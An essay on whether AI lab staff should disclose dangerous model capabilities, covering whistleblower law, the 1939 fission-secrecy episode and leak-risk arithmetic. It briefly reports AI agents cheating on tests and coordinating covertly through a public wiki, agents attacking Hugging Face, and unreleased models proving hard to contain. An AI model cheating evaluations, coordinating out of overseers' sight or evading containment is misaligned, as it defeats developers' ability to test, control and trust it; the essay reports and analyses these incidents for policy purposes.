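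Concern for public safety is probably common among staff who study the risks of AI. It gives them a good reason to protect model weights, which a thief might use to hurt people. It may also lead them to warn the public about what a model can do, but it can persuade them to keep quiet if they think a warning would help attackers more than the public. Rotblat left Los Alamos because he objected to the atomic bomb, but he still kept its secrets.

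The belief that outsiders need to know has some basis in American law. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that developers have no general duty to disclose alarming new capabilities or deceptive behaviour that have not yet caused concrete harm. Senator Chris Coons, who supports legal protection for AI whistleblowers, has complained that technology companies know far more about their products' risks than regulators, independent researchers and the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

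Some information about dangerous capabilities is of no use to most outsiders. If a model finds flaws in hospital software, the firm that maintains the software needs to know, but telling everyone else before it has fixed them mainly helps criminals. This objection to disclosure is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself, for instance because it evades human control. No outside firm can fix that, and legislators can't decide what to do about it unless they know. But publicity may also worsen the danger, because a rival that hears about a powerful new model may rush its own and skip safety tests.

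An incident at OpenAI shows why staff might think that secrecy mainly serves the company. In 2026 its AI agents spent about two months using a little-used German programming wiki to share tips on cheating in tests that OpenAI had set them. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone, but that denial does not fully address the claim about executives.

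The agents had left their tips on a public wiki, so it is hard to see how OpenAI's silence would have hindered an attacker. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to ask the company when it had learned of such incidents and why it had not disclosed them. OpenAI said that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting them. It promised to publish a disclosure framework within weeks. A company can have honest reasons to delay, because it may need time to find out what happened, and an early announcement could have sent imitators to the wiki. Secrecy can also benefit both the company and the public, so an employee who sees only part of the company's reasoning may wrongly assume that executives are protecting themselves.

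Staff may also have reason to think internal complaints are useless. At OpenAI, some who warned about lax security thought management cared more about speed. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the company also dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Her former colleagues cannot easily tell who is right, and some may decide it is safer to say nothing to managers.

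An internal reporting channel can work without staff knowing. The company may fix a problem but be unable to tell the person who reported it because the details are confidential. A manager may also consider a warning properly and disagree with it. An employee who calls every internal channel useless may only mean that none produced the decision they wanted.

If half of a developer's staff held each of the four beliefs, and the beliefs were independent, one person in 16 would hold all four, or about 62 people at a company of 1,000. The true number could be higher, because someone who distrusts the executives will probably doubt both their reasons for secrecy and their response to complaints. Most of these people would still keep quiet, since they could lose their jobs for disclosing.

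No study seems to have compared what different kinds of insider disclose. Careless workers may reveal dangerous facts more often, and a self-interested employee of a listed company could sell such a fact to an investor. The argument is therefore plausible for deliberate public disclosure but unproven. If it is right, a developer cannot prevent such disclosures by persuading employees who act on conscience to respect its security rules in general, because they may already accept every rule about model weights. The developer would have to give them better reasons for keeping the particular fact secret, or tell someone outside who can act on it.

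### The attempt to keep fission secret

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939, before any government had ordered them to keep nuclear fission secret. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms can split. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, realised that if each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, suggesting that physicists might hold back results on this question.

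Joliot-Curie did not reply, and in March his group published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who was also in New York, had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication. Szilard's allies then won support from physicists in Britain and asked the French again. Joliot-Curie refused in early April, partly because news of related American work had already reached the press. The New York physicists then published too, since withholding their results would no longer keep anything secret.

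On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. Two days later, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. They might have written anyway, because the discovery of fission was already public. But the fact Szilard had been trying to hide was a large part of what made pursuing a nuclear explosive worthwhile to an expert. His case is therefore a serious warning against assuming that disclosing a fact is harmless as long as the method stays secret.

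Voluntary secrecy worked much better after the war began. Joliot-Curie's group stopped publishing its main results and in October 1939 left a sealed paper on chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences. In 1940 Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result for graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the absence of Fermi's measurements mattered.

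American journals also agreed in 1940 to send papers on fission to a committee led by the physicist Gregory Breit, which asked authors to delay publication. Authors could keep their original submission date, so they still got credit for being first. The arrangement did not stop two physicists in California from publishing the discovery of neptunium in June 1940. British scientists protested because the element pointed the way to plutonium.

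The physicists had no legal duty to keep quiet, so these arrangements depended on their consent. The war had convinced them that the danger was real, and the committee gave them a common procedure that protected their careers. When Szilard asked for secrecy in early 1939, the war had not begun and no such procedure existed. It also helped that only a few laboratories did the work, since one refusal had been enough to ruin his attempt.

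Even when secrecy protects the details of research, it can reveal that the research is happening. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An AI developer's rivals could draw similar conclusions if its researchers suddenly stopped publishing on a subject.

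### What AI staff have disclosed

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company backed down after press coverage. Whistleblowers also complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting violations, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*.

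In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind claimed a "right to warn" about advanced AI in a public letter. They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and that staff should try reporting risks internally before going public if companies set up a proper way to report them anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. This is good evidence that at least some conscientious staff distinguish between disclosing a danger and disclosing the company's methods, and would use an internal channel if they trusted it.

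Staff have since spoken out in much larger numbers. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the world might one day need to pace AI's advance (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories revealed no secrets, and OpenAI did not treat the letter as disloyal.

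A developer needs to distinguish this kind of open advocacy from other acts.

| Act | What the person passes on | To whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open advocacy | Opinions and public information | Anyone | Signing "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Whistleblowing | Evidence of wrongdoing or danger | Someone able to act on it | Reporting a hidden test result to a regulator |
| Leak | Protected information, without authorisation | Outsiders, often journalists | Telling Reuters about an undisclosed incident |
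| Espionage | Protected information, secretly | A foreign government | Fuchs's reports to the Soviet Union |

These acts can overlap, but the differences between them matter for security. Punishing an employee for signing a letter would not protect any secrets, and it would probably lead colleagues to raise their concerns anonymously with journalists instead.

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI talked to a journalist for *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared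 executives would choose profits over safety.

These complaints match several beliefs in the argument about conscientious disclosure. The sources revealed that the models were powerful and hard to control, but Mills's article contains only a general account of how developers train them. An attacker would learn little from it, especially since the companies had already shown what unreleased models could do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rivals may have learned more, because they could infer from the article how far ahead the two companies are.

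Like the earlier reports about OpenAI's security, the article cannot show how common these worries are. The sources also included people outside the companies, and their motives are unknown. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

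### Legal protection for whistleblowers

An employee who reports a danger without going to a journalist has some legal protection, but that protection depends heavily on where they work, what their job is and whom they tell. The table compares the main rules with a bill before the US Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Bill | In force |
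| Reports covered | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of SB 53 | Substantial and specific dangers, breaches of federal law | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Protected recipients | Managers able to act, state attorney general, federal authorities | Managers able to act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Employer, authorities, the public in limited cases |
| An important gap | Most employees | Disclosure to the public | Dangers that break no rule |

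SB 53 sets a high threshold for a catastrophic danger, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who thinks a model could kill 20 people might not qualify for protection. The law also protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, so an engineer who discovers a dangerous result while doing other work may not be protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. The law does require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who used it informed, which may reduce the impression that complaints disappear.

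AI workers can also take concerns to New York's attorney general, whose office urged them in September 2026 to report unsafe or illegal practices through its confidential portal, which accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception among the states, most of which protect only reports of lawbreaking.

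The federal bill would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-October, when the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it. A month earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had asked the Senate in a letter for binding AI safety standards. They listed whistleblower protection only among further measures that deserved attention.

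LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the bill would fill a significant gap by protecting reports about dangers to public safety. A whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief, and would have to show only that the report contributed to the employer's retaliation. Successful claimants could get their jobs back, with double their lost pay. Employers could not use confidentiality agreements against protected reports. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill is better than California's law and that it also protects employers' legitimate interests, such as trade secrets.

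*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill of that name but identifies several weaknesses. The bill covers a danger only if the company has failed to respond appropriately, and it does not define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to almost any action it had taken and argue that the whistleblower has no protection. The bill also leaves out researchers at independent organisations who test a developer's models without working for it, and it does not explicitly prohibit a company from retaliating through an employee's visa. For a foreign researcher, the threat of having to leave the country may be worse than losing a job.

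Gitau and colleagues would also protect disclosure to the public when official reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. The EU's whistleblower directive already does so in similar circumstances. But it protects reports of breaches of the law, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco.

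The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Nolan's account of the wiki incident gives the deadline as 15 days, or two for the most severe cases. However, the EU code that OpenAI signed sets no deadline for an event of that kind, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. If companies had a clear duty to report such events, staff would have less reason to disclose them.

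Companies have also made their own promises. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. The same month, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and that it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These promises are useful but limited, because a company can change its own policy and because permission to criticise the company does not cover revealing a confidential test result.

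### Whether fair handling keeps concerns inside

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a security measure, starting at their second level. An employee who can safely report a danger has less reason to leak information about it, and may also be more willing to report a colleague who is stealing.

The most direct evidence on this point comes from the Ethics Resource Center's *Encouraging Employee Reporting Through Procedural Justice*, a survey of 612 people who had used ethics hotlines at five companies. Respondents rated whether the process was fair, whether they got the outcome they wanted and whether they accepted it. Acceptance was more strongly linked to fair procedure (0.49) than to a favourable outcome (0.35). Once the analysis included these two judgements, whether investigators had confirmed the complaint made almost no difference to acceptance.

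This pattern also held among the 45% of respondents who knew nothing about the outcome of their report, with figures of 0.51 and 0.25. That matters for an AI developer, which often cannot tell an employee how it handled a secret danger. But fair handling did not satisfy everyone. About 68% of all respondents were generally unwilling to accept the outcome, and 31% of those, or about 21% of all respondents, would consider taking the matter outside the company.

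The survey has several limitations. Only 13% of the callers who had expressed interest completed it, and dissatisfied people seem to have been more likely to do so. The measure of acceptance included a question about whether people were pleased with how the company had handled their report, which is close to asking whether the process was fair, so the link between acceptance and perceived fairness is probably weaker than it looks. The survey also recorded what people said they might do, not whether they contacted a journalist or regulator.

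The type of complaint also matters. In disputes about promotions, transfers and similar personnel decisions, acceptance was linked much more strongly to fair procedure than to the outcome (0.55 against 0.29). In complaints about violence, harassment and discrimination, it was linked slightly more strongly to the outcome (0.47 against 0.43). The complaint of an employee who thinks a model could kill people, or who objects to a whole programme as Snowden did, is probably closer to the second type. A developer may therefore be able to keep many ordinary grievances internal by handling them fairly, but it may have to delay a release or inform the government in response to a serious warning.

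### The risk of telling more people

The main security objection to whistleblower channels is that they give more people access to secrets. A report may reach hotline staff, lawyers, directors, regulators and members of Congress, many of whom work on systems less secure than the developer's. A thief might also copy documents and claim to be a whistleblower if caught.

Whether a reporting channel reduces the risk of disclosure depends on how many more people learn the secret through it and how much it changes the employee's behaviour. In an invented example, 50 people know a dangerous fact, and each has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it within a year. One more employee is worried about the danger and has a 30% chance of telling a journalist if there is no other way to report it. With a channel, 20 more people would learn the fact.

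| Illustrative case | Worried employee's chance of going public | Chance of at least one disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | 30% | 33% |
| Trusted channel, careful recipients (0.1% each) | 10% | 16% |
| Trusted channel, careless recipients (1% each) | 10% | 30% |
| Distrusted channel, careless recipients (1% each) | 30% | 46% |

If the people who receive reports are careful, the channel is worthwhile as long as it reduces the employee's chance of going public from 30% to below about 28.6%. If they are careless, it has to reduce that chance to about 14%. In this example, a channel that staff distrust is worse than none, because it adds people who might leak the secret without making the worried employee less likely to go public. The calculation leaves out the benefit of someone fixing the danger.

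Supporters of these channels can also reply that most reports need not contain the method. An employee can tell a regulator that a model helped testers make a dangerous substance without describing the method. The whistleblower rules also do not protect someone who passes secrets to a competitor or a foreign government. The first point is weaker when the company denies the danger, because investigators may then need the test records, which may contain the method.

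Investigators could examine such records on the developer's premises, so that no copies leave. OpenAI did something similar after its agents attacked Hugging Face, inviting two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, into its offices for a few days. But OpenAI set the terms, and the investigation covered only about a week of events. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the developer's goodwill for future access. An inspector chosen by a regulator could work under the same physical restrictions without depending on that goodwill.
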